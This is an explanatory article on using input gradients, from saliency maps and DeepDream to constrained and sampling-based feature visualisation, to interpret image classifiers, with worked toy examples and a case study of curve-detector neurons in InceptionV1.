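# Using gradients to ask a trained model what it sees, and how far its outputs reveal its beliefs

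## What does it mean to ask a model a question with gradients?

A gradient query is any use of a trained neural network's derivatives, with the network's weights fixed, to find what would change one of its responses. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which are set by training on examples. The function is differentiable, so for any input one can compute how much an output would change if each part of the input changed slightly. Since at least 2009, researchers have used these derivatives to produce pictures that a chosen part of an image network responds to strongly, and many have read the pictures as evidence of what the network learned to detect. The best-known examples are the DeepDream images of 2015, in which animals appear in clouds. Researchers have used the derivatives of language models in similar ways.

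"Question" and "answer" are figures of speech here. A person chooses a response of the network, computes its derivative and interprets the result. Interpretation is the hard part because the result depends on both the network and the procedure that produced it.

### What a classifier computes

An image classifier takes in a picture as a list of numbers and returns one score for each category it can name. In a small standard example from Stanford's computer vision course (*CS231n 10th Anniversary Lecture 2*, 2025), a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels is 3,072 numbers, three per pixel, and the classifier turns them into 10 scores. Research networks are larger. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) queries one trained on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 categories.

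Layers of simple computing elements, called neurons, turn the input into the scores. Most networks in this field are convolutional, meaning they apply the same small filters at every position in the picture. The responses of one filter across all positions form a channel. A "unit" is whichever part a researcher queries, whether a neuron, a channel or an output.

The raw class scores go by the name of logits. A logit can take any value, positive or negative. A function called softmax turns the whole list of them into probabilities that sum to one:

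P_c = exp(S_c) / Σ_j exp(S_j)

Here S_c is the score of class c, and the sum runs over all classes. The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. With two classes, scores of 2 and 0 give probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, and so do scores of −3 and −5. A high probability therefore means that one class scores well above the others, which can happen even when every score is low.

### Two uses of the same derivative

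During training, a program compares the network's output with the correct label, expresses the error as a single number L (the loss), and computes the derivative of L with respect to every weight. It then moves the weights, written θ, a little way downhill:

θ ← θ − ε ∂L/∂θ

A gradient query leaves θ alone. It differentiates a chosen response a(x) with respect to the input x, and moves the input uphill:

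x ← x + η ∂a(x)/∂x

The number η is the step size. The derivative ∂a(x)/∂x is the input gradient. It has one entry for every number in the input, and together the entries give the direction in which the response rises most steeply from the current x. Backpropagation computes both derivatives by applying the chain rule layer by layer, from output to input. In their survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) describe the query as closely related to training, except that the parameters stay frozen and the input changes.

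A classifier with two input features in place of thousands of pixels makes the arithmetic visible. Let its score for "car" be

s = 2x₁ + 0.5x₂ − 1

and let the alternative, "not a car", have a fixed score of zero, so that softmax reduces to p = 1/(1 + exp(−s)). Suppose that the cars in the training data sit near the point (1, 1). There the score is 1.5 and the probability 0.82.

At that point, the derivative of the score with respect to the two feature weights is (1, 1), which is the training example. The derivative with respect to the input is (2, 0.5), which is the pair of weights. So training uses the weight gradient to put information about the data into the model, and we can use the input gradient to learn about the model.

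Gradient ascent from (0, 0) with a step size of 0.1 adds 0.2 to x₁ and 0.05 to x₂ at each step, so the input reaches (2, 0.5) after ten steps.

| Input | Score | Probability of "car" |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), the start | −1 | 0.27 |
| (1, 1), a typical training car | 1.5 | 0.82 |
| (2, 0.5), after ten steps | 3.25 | 0.96 |

The query shows that a unit of x₁ counts four times as much as a unit of x₂. Nobody could have learned this by looking through the training cars, since both features are near 1 in all of them. But the result is a poor picture of a car. It has twice as much of the first feature as any real car and half as much of the second, yet the classifier gives it a higher probability than it gives a real car. The choice of ten steps was also arbitrary, because a linear score has no maximum and the person running the search has to decide when to stop. After a hundred steps, the input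 would be (20, 5), the score 41.5, and the probability indistinguishable from 1.

The direction of the climb also depends on the units and coordinates used to describe the input, because these determine how distance is measured and therefore which direction is steepest. Suppose someone records the second feature in units four times as large, so that x₂ = 4u. The score becomes 2x₁ + 2u − 1. The classifier still gives every car the same probability, but ten steps of the same size now end at x₁ = 2 and u = 2, which is (2, 8) in the old units. Pixels share a common scale, but a researcher can also climb in other coordinates. In *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, for instance, Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) adjust the spatial frequencies that make up a picture instead of its pixels.

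### One gradient, or many steps

Some queries compute the gradient only once, in one backward pass through the network. Simonyan and colleagues proposed such a query to explain a network's decision about a single photograph. They reasoned that in a linear model, the size of each weight gives the importance of the corresponding pixel. A deep network is far from linear, but near a given photograph a linear function approximates its class score, and the weights of that function are the gradient of the score with respect to the pixels at that photograph. For each pixel, they took the largest absolute value of the gradient across the three colour channels and displayed the results as an image called a saliency map. Bright areas mark the pixels where a small change would alter the score most.

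They also tested the maps by using them to locate objects in the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest. They took the most salient 5 per cent of pixels as a sample of the object and the least salient 30 per cent as a sample of the background, and a colour-based segmentation program used these samples to outline the object. The boxes drawn from these outlines had an error rate of 46.4 per cent. The winning system, which was trained in localisation, reached 29.9 per cent, and their own entry from the previous year, also trained on marked locations, reached 50.0 per cent. The network behind the maps had learned only from category labels, so the gradient evidently contained information about where objects were. But the contest measured only position, and the boxes depended partly on the segmentation program, so the result does not establish that the network based its answers on the bright pixels.

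Activation maximisation repeats the step, recomputing the gradient at each new input until the chosen unit responds strongly. For the linear car score, repetition moves the input further but adds no new information, because the gradient is (2, 0.5) everywhere. In a deep network the gradient varies with the input, so the path can bend, and the final input can contain structure that no single gradient along the way showed. A saliency map is meant to explain the response to one image, whereas *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) describes activation maximisation visualisations as attempts to explain a unit's general sensitivity, which is a much larger claim to rest on one synthetic input.

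### Scores or probabilities

A search on a class output can try to increase either the class's score or its probability. In the car example, only one score can vary, so this choice affects the speed of the search but not its direction. When the scores of other classes also vary, the choice can change the answer. Suppose we replace the fixed alternative with a second class, "truck", with score t = 2x₁ − x₂. The gradient of the car score is still (2, 0.5), but the probability of "car" now depends on the difference s − t = 1.5x₂ − 1, which doesn't include x₁ because x₁ raises both scores equally. A search on the score would therefore mostly increase x₁, while a search on the probability would increase only x₂. Two thirds of the resulting increase in s − t would come from lowering the truck score and one third from raising the car score.

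This was the worry that led Simonyan and colleagues to maximise scores. A search can raise a class's probability by suppressing the other classes, and they wanted it to concentrate on the class in question. They tried probabilities as well and found the resulting images less distinct. Four years later Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, an article that set out the standard techniques, likewise reported better pictures from scores but doubted that the reason was settled. Perhaps, they suggested, softmax is simply hard to optimise through. The formula makes that plausible:

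∂P_c/∂x = P_c (∂S_c/∂x − Σ_j P_j ∂S_j/∂x)

The factor P_c in front is about 0.001 when a network with 1,000 classes starts from an uninformative input, so the gradient is very small at first. Taking logarithms removes the factor without changing the location of the maximum. *Feature Visualization* mentions trying a similar equivalent reformulation and seeing no improvement over raw probabilities. This is some evidence that small gradients aren't the only problem, though it is an impression from practice, reported without measurements.

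Maximising a class's probability instead of its score also has an advantage. Nguyen and colleagues point out that an image made to maximise the score for "hartebeest" is likely to excite the output for "impala" as well, and sometimes other units respond more strongly than the target. Maximising the score shows what counts as evidence for a class, while maximising the probability, which softmax computes from the scores of all the classes, shows what distinguishes it from the others. Most work has kept to scores. In 2025, Zhu and Cangelosi still gave much the same reason for this choice when they applied the method to three convolutional networks and a vision transformer, which splits a picture into patches and relates them all to one another.

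### From preferred stimuli to DeepDream

The idea of describing a cell by what excites it comes from neuroscience. In the 1950s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed pictures to a cat while recording from its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired strongly for a bar of light at particular positions and angles. Neuroscientists call such an input the cell's preferred stimulus. Hubel and Wiesel could only try one picture after another, but with an artificial network the derivative shows how to change the picture to excite a unit more.

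Erhan, Bengio and colleagues named activation maximisation in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009). Researchers at the time commonly displayed a network's first-layer weights as small images, but had no comparable way to look at deeper layers. They could collect the real images that activated a unit most, but still had to decide how many to keep and work out what the images had in common and which part of each caused the response. Erhan and colleagues instead searched all inputs of a fixed magnitude for one that strongly activated the unit. They started with random pixels, took gradient steps to increase the activation, rescaled the image after each step to the average magnitude of the training images, and stopped when the activation barely increased.

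Erhan and colleagues trained their networks, without labels, on handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels and on 12 by 12 patches of natural scenes. For units in the third layer, they ran the search from nine random starting points, and most runs produced roughly the same pattern. This surprised them, because the response of such a unit is a highly irregular function of the input and could have had many separate peaks. They also fed each unit's optimal pattern to the other units and found that the patterns were mostly specific to their own units. Both checks help test whether a pattern reflects the unit or just the starting point. On somewhat larger patches, 20 by 20 pixels, the search no longer settled on a single pattern. They also acknowledged that the result need not be a possible image. When they forced pixel values for the digits to stay within the valid range, the patterns got worse, and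 they argued that they were looking for a filter-like pattern anyway.

Simonyan and colleagues carried the method over to large classifiers trained on labelled photographs. Labels solved a practical problem, because it was now known in advance which output stood for which category. They started from a blank image and maximised

S_c(I) − λ‖I‖²

where the second term penalises images with large pixel values and λ sets how heavily. The pictures showed several aspects of a category's appearance at once, scattered over a single frame.

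For the car score, Erhan's rule gives (1.37, 0.34), with a probability of 0.87, when the size of the input is set to that of a typical car. Simonyan's penalty with λ = 0.5 gives (2, 0.5), exactly where the ten steps ended. Both points have the four-to-one ratio that comes from the classifier, but their distance from the origin depends on the rule the researcher picked. Neither rule leads back to the cars at (1, 1).

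The method reached a wide public in June 2015 through a Google blog post, *Inceptionism*, in which Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) turned random noise into a picture of bananas. They wrote that the search did not work well until they required the image to have statistics like those of natural images, with neighbouring pixels correlated. Later work has largely consisted of developing such requirements. In a famous example from the post, the pictures generated for "dumbbell" contained dumbbells, but always with a muscular arm attached. Mordvintsev and colleagues guessed that the network might never have received a picture of a dumbbell without someone holding it. This is a natural guess, but the post does not describe inspecting the training photographs or testing the network on a picture of a dumbbell alone.

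The same post introduced the variant that the public came to know as DeepDream, after the code that Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) discussed two weeks later in *DeepDream*. One starts with a photograph, picks a layer rather than a class, and amplifies whatever is already active in it. *Feature Visualization* gives the quantity to maximise as the square of the layer's activations. The derivative of a² is 2a ∂a/∂x, so a unit that already responds strongly changes the image more than one that barely responds, and each round widens the gap. A cloud that looks faintly like a bird turns into a detailed bird. Lower layers produced strokes and ornament, while higher ones produced whole objects, mostly animals, because the network had trained mostly on pictures of animals. Google's later visualisation library Lucid, which Olah and Satyanarayan (2018) announced in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*,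 grew out of this work, and the same tools produced both research figures and DeepDream art.

### Two readings of the answer

A picture of this kind can be read as evidence of what the model learned. *Feature Visualization* gives a causal argument for this reading. A collection of real images mixes the things that drive a unit with things that merely accompany them, whereas the search adds only what raises the unit's response. The car example supports this, since the gradient revealed an imbalance between the features that could not be seen in the training cars. Recent pictures also look persuasive. When Zhu and Cangelosi maximised the "ladybug" score in four different networks, red and black spots appeared in all four.

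The rival reading is that the picture shows what the search did. The result depends on the starting point, step size, stopping rule, coordinates and constraints, and the search can reach images unlike any photograph. *Feature Visualization* also provides some evidence for this reading. Without constraints, the search returns noise-like patterns, which the article describes as "kind of cheating". Geirhos and colleagues deny that such visualisations explain how networks process natural images, although they still regard them as useful for studying individual parts of a network.

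The car example shows that a single answer can support both readings. The direction (2, 0.5) correctly reflects the classifier's weights, given the units, but the end point (2, 0.5) also depends on the decision to stop after ten steps. With two features, we can separate the two by reading the formula. A network with millions of weights has no formula we can check this way, so we need other evidence: whether different searches agree, whether real images confirm what the synthetic image suggests, and whether the network processes the synthetic image as it processes photographs.

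Much of the writing on the subject avoids this problem through its choice of verbs. The Google post describes what the network "considers" a banana and what it "thought" dumbbells looked like. One could likewise say that the two-feature classifier believes (2, 0.5) is a car, and believes it more firmly than it does of any real car, but this would mean only that a formula returns 0.96 at one point and 0.82 at another. "Believes" is so far only a manner of speaking, and a gradient cannot by itself make it more than that, because we need separate criteria for what counts as belief.

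## How is the search made to return a recognisable picture?

An unconstrained search on a deep network usually produces fine-grained patterns that nobody can recognise, partly because of how such networks are built, so researchers restrict the search. *Feature Visualization* places the restrictions on a scale from weak to strong. At the weak end, the search can make any change that raises the unit's response, while at the strong end it can only choose among real photographs. Stronger restrictions make the picture look more like a photograph, but they also make it harder to tell which parts of the picture came from the network.

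### What a classifier's gradient leaves out

Bayes' rule shows why a classifier needs help. Suppose we want a picture x that is typical of a class y, meaning that p(x|y) is high. Taking logarithms of the rule gives

log p(x|y) = log p(y|x) + log p(x) − log p(y)

The last term does not depend on the picture x, so its gradient is zero. Of the two remaining gradients, the classifier supplies only that of log p(y|x). As in the truck example, this term rewards only what separates the class from its alternatives. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, use the example of a jaguar, which a network can identify by its spots while ignoring its four legs. A search on p(y|x) alone might then return spots without an animal. The prior p(x) has to supply the rest of the animal, because a picture of spots floating in space is less plausible than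 one of a whole animal.

The two-feature car classifier shows both the benefit and the danger of adding a prior. Its training cars sat near (1, 1), but ten steps of gradient ascent ended at (2, 0.5). If we add a prior under which inputs follow a normal distribution centred on (1, 1), with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each direction, the maximum of log p(y|x) + log p(x) is at (1.08, 1.02), which resembles a car. If we then swap the classifier's weights, so that the score is 0.5x₁ + 2x₂ − 1, the same prior gives (1.02, 1.08). The two pictures are nearly identical, even though the classifiers rely mainly on different features. Widening the prior to a standard deviation of 2 separates the answers, to (1.53, 1.13) and (1.13, 1.53), but neither is as typical a car as before.

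Every search has a prior, even if nobody states it. Nguyen and colleagues point out that an unconstrained search treats all images as equally likely. The penalty λ‖I‖² that Simonyan and colleagues used is, up to a constant, the negative logarithm of a normal distribution with variance 1/(2λ) centred on a blank image. This distribution describes photographs badly because it treats neighbouring pixels as independent, while in photographs they tend to match.

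The identity holds exactly only for log-probabilities. Most searches maximise a logit instead, and a hidden unit has no class probability. In both cases researchers maximise a(x) − R(x), where a is the response and R is a penalty that replaces −log p(x) by analogy.

### Penalties, blurring and small movements

A penalty on pixel size prevents a few extreme pixels from dominating, but it leaves most of the noise in place. Another common penalty, total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels and so favours smooth pictures. One can also skip the penalty and alter the picture directly after each step:

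x ← r(x + η ∂a/∂x)

Here r is any operation that makes the picture slightly more regular, such as a blur. Yosinski and colleagues combined four such operations. They shrank all pixel values a little, blurred the picture every few steps, set faint pixels to zero, and set to zero the pixels that contributed least to the response, which they estimated by multiplying each pixel by its gradient. The last two operations clear the background. Nearly every pixel has some gradient, so without them the search covers the whole frame with faint patterns that each raise the response slightly.

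Blurring weakens all fine detail, including the edges of objects, whether or not the unit responds to them. *Feature Visualization* reports a slight improvement from bilateral filters, which smooth a picture while preserving its strong edges.

Random movement tests the unit's response rather than the look of the picture. Before each step, the program shifts, rotates and rescales the picture by small random amounts. A pattern that works only when exactly aligned with the network's grid gains in one step and loses in the next, while a pattern that works in any nearby position keeps growing. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert made most of the pictures in *Feature Visualization* in 2,560 steps, each with a shift of up to 16 pixels, a rotation of up to 5 degrees and a change of scale of up to 5 per cent, followed by another shift of up to 8 pixels. The assumption is that whatever the unit responds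 to survives these movements, so the method would give a misleading picture of a unit that depends on exact position.

All these restrictions are local. A search for "bell pepper" tends to return several pieces of pepper scattered over the frame. Changing pixels one by one makes it much easier to add another patch of skin than to assemble a single pepper, so the search would return scattered pieces even if the network had learned the shape of a whole pepper. The pieces therefore don't settle the question Nguyen and colleagues ask, which is whether the network learned that shape or only the shiny green skin.

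### Waves instead of pixels

Any picture is a sum of waves, some coarse and some fine, and the Fourier transform gives the strength and position of each. In photographs, the coarse waves are much stronger than the fine ones. *Feature Visualization* uses these waves as the coordinates for its searches, scaled so that all frequencies have equal energy in typical pictures. It also makes a similar correction for the correlation between colours.

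As in the car example, rescaling a coordinate changes the path of the search. The scale multiplies each step twice, once through the gradient and again when we convert back. If a fine wave is typically a tenth as strong as a coarse one, the same pixel gradient moves it only a hundredth as far.

After this change of coordinates, every picture is still reachable and every maximum is still a maximum, but the search may arrive at a different one. *Feature Visualization* leaves open whether the new coordinates only speed up the search or also affect which maximum it finds. The ordinary search kept producing better pictures as the number of steps grew exponentially, which suggests that it was just slow. But the new coordinates seemed to reduce noise even with every other restriction switched off.

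MACO, or magnitude-constrained optimisation, which Fel and colleagues introduced in 2023, fixes the strength of every wave and lets the search change only the waves' positions, or phases. Fine waves therefore cannot grow at the expense of coarse ones. This guarantees only a realistic spectrum, since a natural set of strengths with random phases gives a cloudy texture. The claim in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2025) that MACO keeps the result within the distribution of natural images is therefore too strong.

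The choice of unit also matters a great deal. Yamauchi and colleagues used MACO, with the same constraint on the picture in every test, to picture the six neurons that contributed most to a prediction. They then tested whether the pictures preserved what had led to that prediction. Top-1 accuracy was 0.92 for ResNet-50, a convolutional network, but only 0.11 for a vision transformer. When they targeted sparse autoencoder features in the transformer instead of neurons, accuracy rose to 0.99. These features come from a second network that learns to represent the first one's activity with few active elements.

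VITAL (Gorgun, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) goes further by matching distributions of features from real images. It still looks for a single best picture under a constraint, so *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) classes it with MACO as activation maximisation.

### Pictures that another network can draw

A stronger restriction is to let the search use only pictures from an image generator. In the 2016 version that Nguyen and colleagues describe in their survey, the generator G turns a code h of 4,096 numbers into a picture. Its makers trained it to reconstruct ImageNet photographs from the activity of one layer of CaffeNet, a standard classifier, and added a second training objective that rewarded realism. The search then changes the code and leaves the pixels to the generator:

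h ← h + η ∂a(G(h))/∂h

The chain rule carries the gradient back through the classifier to the pixels, then through the generator to the code. This removes any change to the pixels that the generator cannot produce. The code has 4,096 numbers, while a CaffeNet input has about 155,000 pixel values, so the search covers only a small fraction of the possible pictures, but most of those are recognisable. The results had more natural colours and more coherent objects than earlier pictures. They also closely resembled the nine real images that activated each unit most strongly, so they had little of the variety that one might expect a synthetic search to add.

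Nguyen and colleagues warn that a powerful prior such as this generator may produce misleading pictures, because a visual feature could come from the generator, the network under study or both. To test the generator, they trained CaffeNet on photographs with the colour channels swapped, then used the generator to search for the network's preferred stimuli. The pictures came out in the swapped colours, although such pictures are unrealistic under the generator's prior, so the prior did not override the classifier's information about colour. The test does not show whether the prior would override information about shape, such as that of an animal, because swapping colours leaves outlines unchanged.

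### Sampling instead of maximising

Even with a perfect prior, the most probable picture can be unlike any typical one. If a picture consists of 3,072 numbers, each drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, the most probable picture is a uniform grey, with every number at zero. But almost every draw looks like television static and lies about 55 units (the square root of 3,072) from the grey picture. A bound that Zhou and colleagues derive implies that the chance of a draw falling within half that distance of the grey picture is less than exp(−432).

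In May 2026 they proposed to draw samples instead of seeking a maximum. Let p be the distribution of natural images and s(x) the activation of the chosen feature. They look for a distribution q whose average activation reaches a set level while q stays as close to p as possible. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(q/p) under q. Minimising this divergence minus β times the average activation, with the total probability fixed at one, gives log(q/p) = βs + constant, and therefore

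q(x) ∝ p(x) exp(βs(x))

Statisticians call this exponential tilting. With β = 0 the samples are ordinary pictures, and as β grows, more of them excite the feature. If s is log p(y|x) and β is 1, the formula reduces to Bayes' rule, and q is the distribution of pictures given the class. For that case, Nguyen and colleagues had already described a sampler that adds random noise to the gradient steps. The newer proposal covers internal features that have no class probability.

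The simplest example has p = N(0, 1) and s(x) = x. Completing the square gives

exp(−x²/2) exp(βx) = exp(β²/2) exp(−(x − β)²/2)

so q is N(β, 1). The whole distribution moves up by β and keeps its width, whereas a search for the maximum of s would run off to infinity. With β = 2, the average score is 2 and the KL divergence from p is β²/2, which is also 2. We could reach the same average by keeping only the draws above 1.57, much as one might keep only the photographs that excite a unit most. But that distribution has a divergence of about 2.85, and three fifths of its draws lie between 1.57 and 2, only just over the threshold.

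Zhou and colleagues compared tilting with thresholds in a two-dimensional toy example. The distribution p had four round clusters, and the score depended on direction and ranged from 0 to 8. They tuned both methods to the same average score and measured total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities two distributions give to the same event.

| Average score | Distance from p, threshold | Distance from p, tilting | Change if the average rises by 0.08, threshold | Change if the average rises by 0.08, tilting |
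|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.203 | 0.150 | 0.017 | 0.013 |
| 6 | 0.418 | 0.314 | 0.032 | 0.015 |
| 7 | 0.620 | 0.510 | 0.035 | 0.019 |

Tilting stayed closer to p and was less sensitive to the exact level. It minimises KL divergence by construction, so it could not have done worse on that measure, but the derivation does not guarantee the same for total variation. The experiment relied on knowing p, and nobody has a formula for the distribution of natural images.

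For real pictures, they replaced p with a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into a picture by removing the noise in many small steps. At each step, their method, EnergyDPS, estimates the finished picture, computes the gradient of the feature's activation on that estimate, and uses the gradient to nudge the unfinished picture. The nudge is an approximation, because exact sampling from q would require a correction at each noise level that cannot be computed in general. They also stop nudging when the activation passes a cap.

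The test of EnergyDPS used 100 random features of DINOv3, a recent image network, found with a variant of the sparse autoencoder. It compared EnergyDPS with MACO and with DiffExplainer, which searches for a text prompt to give an image generator. All three methods were tuned to reach similar activations. Two automated measures, QualiCLIP and NRQM, scored how the pictures looked. Four people who didn't know which method had made the pictures also rated sets of four, from 1 to 4, for how clearly each set showed a shared concept.

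| Method | QualiCLIP | NRQM | Mean human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 0.42 | 4.49 | 2.02 |
| DiffExplainer | 0.33 | 6.75 | 1.79 |
| EnergyDPS | 0.58 | 6.78 | 2.88 |
| EnergyDPS with a faces-only prior | 0.48 | 6.74 | not tested |

The human means in the table average all four raters, but Zhou and colleagues' summary figures (1.92, 1.95 and 2.92) match the average of only three. EnergyDPS comes first in both averages, and each rater put it first, as did two AI models. The raters differed greatly over the size of its lead. One gave it 2.90 against 2.77 for MACO, and another gave it 3.57 against 1.02. The MACO scores may also understate how well that method works, because Zhou and colleagues describe their version as direct optimisation of pixels, while Yamauchi and colleagues describe MACO as a search over phases.

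For the last row of the table, Zhou and colleagues replaced the general diffusion model with one trained on 70,000 pictures of faces. They concluded from the drop in QualiCLIP that a narrow prior can distort the explanation. Yet the faces-only version still beat MACO on both automated measures. A model that has learned only faces is unlikely to produce good pictures of wings or tennis balls, so these measures probably reward a polished picture more than a correct explanation. The human ratings are closer to what we want to know, but they measure whether people see a common concept, which may not be the one the feature responds to.

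### One unit, several pictures

The same unit can produce different pictures depending on the restrictions placed on the search. Yosinski and colleagues tried 300 random combinations of their four restrictions, looked at the results, and kept four combinations that complemented one another. For the "gorilla" output, one combination gave smooth, coarse shapes, another gave fine detail, and others gave sparse outlines of the important parts. The researchers preferred the smooth version but recommended looking at all four together. That is sensible advice, but all four had already passed the same test of whether a person who knew the class liked the picture.

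Varying the starting point usually changes the picture less. Erhan and colleagues found much the same pattern from nine random starts, and Nguyen and colleagues report that this is common in larger networks too. In the network that Yosinski and colleagues studied, pictures from different starts varied more in higher layers, with a large jump at the first layer after the convolutions. They read this as a sign that units in higher layers respond to a wider range of inputs. A more deliberate method sorts the training images into groups and starts from the average of each group, which can bring out different kinds of picture for one unit. If random starts produce the same pattern, the start is ruled out as its source, but the restrictions could still be the source because they are the same in every run.

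One can also ask for variety directly. *Feature Visualization* does this by optimising several pictures at once and adding a term that penalises similarity between them. For each picture k, a matrix G records how strongly the channels i and j of a layer respond at the same positions:

G_ij = Σ_positions a_i a_j

The diversity term is then

C = −Σ_k Σ_{l≠k} cos(G_k, G_l)

where the cosine is 1 for matrices with the same proportions. Because G sums over positions, moving a motif across the frame hardly changes it, so the search has to vary the textures and parts themselves.

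For one unit in GoogLeNet, another image classifier, the ordinary search returned a picture with eyes and downward-curving edges that looked like the top of a dog's head. With the diversity term, some pictures had no eyes and one had edges that curved upwards. They all had a fur-like texture, and the real images that excited the unit included a spoon of similar texture and colour. The first picture did show something that excited the unit, but it suggested too narrow a description. The diversity term can also add unrelated things, though, and *Feature Visualization* gives eyes as its example, the same feature that varied between the pictures for this unit. For another unit, the search returned cats, foxes and cars, which suggests that the unit doesn't respond to a single subject.

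The image also depends on how strongly the feature is activated. Zhou and colleagues used EnergyDPS to generate images for one feature at increasing activations. At low activations, the images showed green surfaces and line markings like those of a tennis court, often with no ball. At high activations, they always included a ball, but the surroundings varied more. A researcher who searched only for the maximum activation would have described this as a tennis-ball feature and missed the court.

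### Removing answers or choosing them

The argument for strong constraints is that they only remove implausible images. A network learns from photographs, so a search that ends in noise may reveal little about how the network handles them. Yosinski and colleagues add that the early failures might have been due to weak constraints. Even with their simple constraints, pictures of beetles showed structure that extended over more than 100 pixels. Blurring and clipping contain no information about beetles, so that structure must have come from the classifier, which had therefore learned more about whole objects than the noisy pictures suggested.

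This argument works well for simple constraints and less well for generators, which do contain information about beetles. It also faces the objection that many different pictures can excite a unit equally, so the constraint decides which of them we see. Zhou and colleagues demonstrated this by adding a second goal to the search, that the picture should match a text prompt about a great white shark. Across four pictures, the feature's activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7 while the match with the prompt rose from 4 to 41, and the content of the pictures changed markedly. In another run, they steered the samples towards an arbitrary reference picture while the activation again stayed roughly constant. They meant to warn against such extra goals, but a prior enters the formula in the same way, as another term added to the feature's score. They partly accept this, writing that a prior built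 on natural images may favour natural-looking explanations and miss unnatural evidence that the model does use.

I think the objection is right about generators, though it does not make their pictures worthless. When several answers would do, removing some of them amounts to choosing among them.

Keeping the prior fixed and changing the unit can show what the prior contributed, as in the test with swapped colours. Zhou and colleagues did this on a larger scale, using the same sampler to make pictures for 100 random neurons and 100 random sparse autoencoder features. A language model, GPT-5.4, rated 74 per cent of the features above 2.5 out of 4, but only 28 per cent of the neurons. The prior was the same for both, so it cannot have produced the clear concepts by itself.

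One can also keep the unit and change the prior. Whatever stays in the picture is then more likely to come from the network, provided that the priors really differ. Two generators trained on the same photographs may add the same background to the same object, and their agreement would then come from the photographs. Another check is to loosen the prior gradually. The two car classifiers gave almost the same results under the tight prior, and only the loose one showed that they relied on different features.

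## What have such pictures shown that other evidence confirmed?

An optimised picture is most useful as evidence when it suggests something that researchers can test without running the optimisation again. They can measure how the unit responds to photographs and drawings, read the weights that feed it, or edit the network and see what fails. Researchers have run all of these tests on a family of curve detectors in one image classifier. Mordvintsev and colleagues reported none of them for the most famous picture, the dumbbell of 2015.

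### The dumbbells and their arms

Mordvintsev and colleagues saw arms in their dumbbell pictures and guessed that the network might never have been shown a dumbbell without one. They offered this as an example of how visualisation can expose a fault in training. The pictures support a weaker claim, that adding an arm raised the dumbbell score. They are weak evidence of how many training photographs contained arms, because the search adds whatever raises the score, even if it was rare in training.

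Suppose that 30 per cent of dumbbell photographs include an arm, compared with 3 per cent of other photographs. Suppose also that the classifier weighs this evidence correctly, by adding the logarithm of the ratio of the two frequencies to its dumbbell score. An arm then adds log(0.30/0.03) = 2.30, and the absence of an arm adds log(0.70/0.97) = −0.33. A search for pictures that maximise the score would therefore put an arm in every one, although 70 per cent of the dumbbell photographs used in training had none.

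The same numbers show that the network need not depend on the arm. A missing arm lowers the dumbbell score by only 0.33, and a clear view of the dumbbell's weights could easily make up for that.

### Curve detectors in InceptionV1

Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) spent months studying ten neurons in an early layer of InceptionV1, the classifier also known as GoogLeNet. In *Curve Detectors*, they claimed that each neuron responds to curves at one orientation, largely regardless of colour, brightness and texture, and that the ten together cover all orientations. Researchers widely agreed that the first layer of such networks detects edges, but they disagreed about whether later neurons respond to anything a person could name. Curves are only slightly more complex than edges, and they are easy to draw, which makes the claim about these ten neurons easy to test.

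The optimised pictures always showed curves, even when the search included a diversity term. They also showed short lines sticking out at right angles to the curve, which nobody had asked for. The researchers called this combing and found it in many other networks. They considered several explanations, such as wheel spokes and the marks on clock faces, but did not settle on one.

An optimised picture shows only what activates a neuron most, and a neuron that responds strongly to curves could also respond moderately to something else. So Cammarata and colleagues examined how one of the ten neurons, 3b:379, responded to ImageNet photographs. It fired for 11 per cent of them. The photographs with the strongest responses contained curves like the one in the optimised picture, and those with weak responses contained curves that were too flat or slightly tilted. Straight lines mostly left the neuron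 near its threshold, while curves more than 45 degrees away from its orientation pushed it furthest below.

Many of the strongest responses of neuron 3b:379 came from photographs of clocks. To find which part of each photograph mattered, the researchers multiplied the activity of every neuron in the previous layer by the weight connecting it to 3b:379 and made a picture of the result. These pictures traced the curves in the photographs, which suggests that the neuron detects curves rather than clocks.

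Nick Cammarata also sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly the neuron had responded to them. His labels agreed well with the strong responses, but he had found no curve in many of the images that drew weaker ones. The researchers partly attributed this to labelling errors, because their pictures of the previous layer's contribution revealed faint curves he had missed. He had also found it hard, after hundreds of images, to tell faint curves from afterimages. This explanation may be right, but the pictures used to support it also came from feature visualisation, so they don't independently confirm it.

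Weak responses make up a smaller share of the neuron's output than of its firings. Its positive activations roughly follow an exponential distribution, in which activations above three times the mean make up only 5 per cent of firings but contribute 20 per cent of the total activation. Cammarata and colleagues therefore weighted each response by its size. Curves and imperfect curves then accounted for 55 per cent of the neuron's output, but the claim that the neuron detects nothing else still relies heavily on mistakes in the labels for the other 45 per cent.

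Drawings gave a cleaner test, because the researchers could vary one property at a time. The drawn curves that produced the strongest responses had about the same orientation and curvature as the curve in the optimised picture, and they raised the neuron's response to as much as 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. The neuron responded to a wide range of radii but only a narrow range of orientations. It responded partially to a sharp angle when one side lined up with the curve, and more strongly as the researchers rounded off the corner. Barely visible changes in orientation or curvature could also move the response by several standard deviations, a weakness that the optimised pictures had not revealed.

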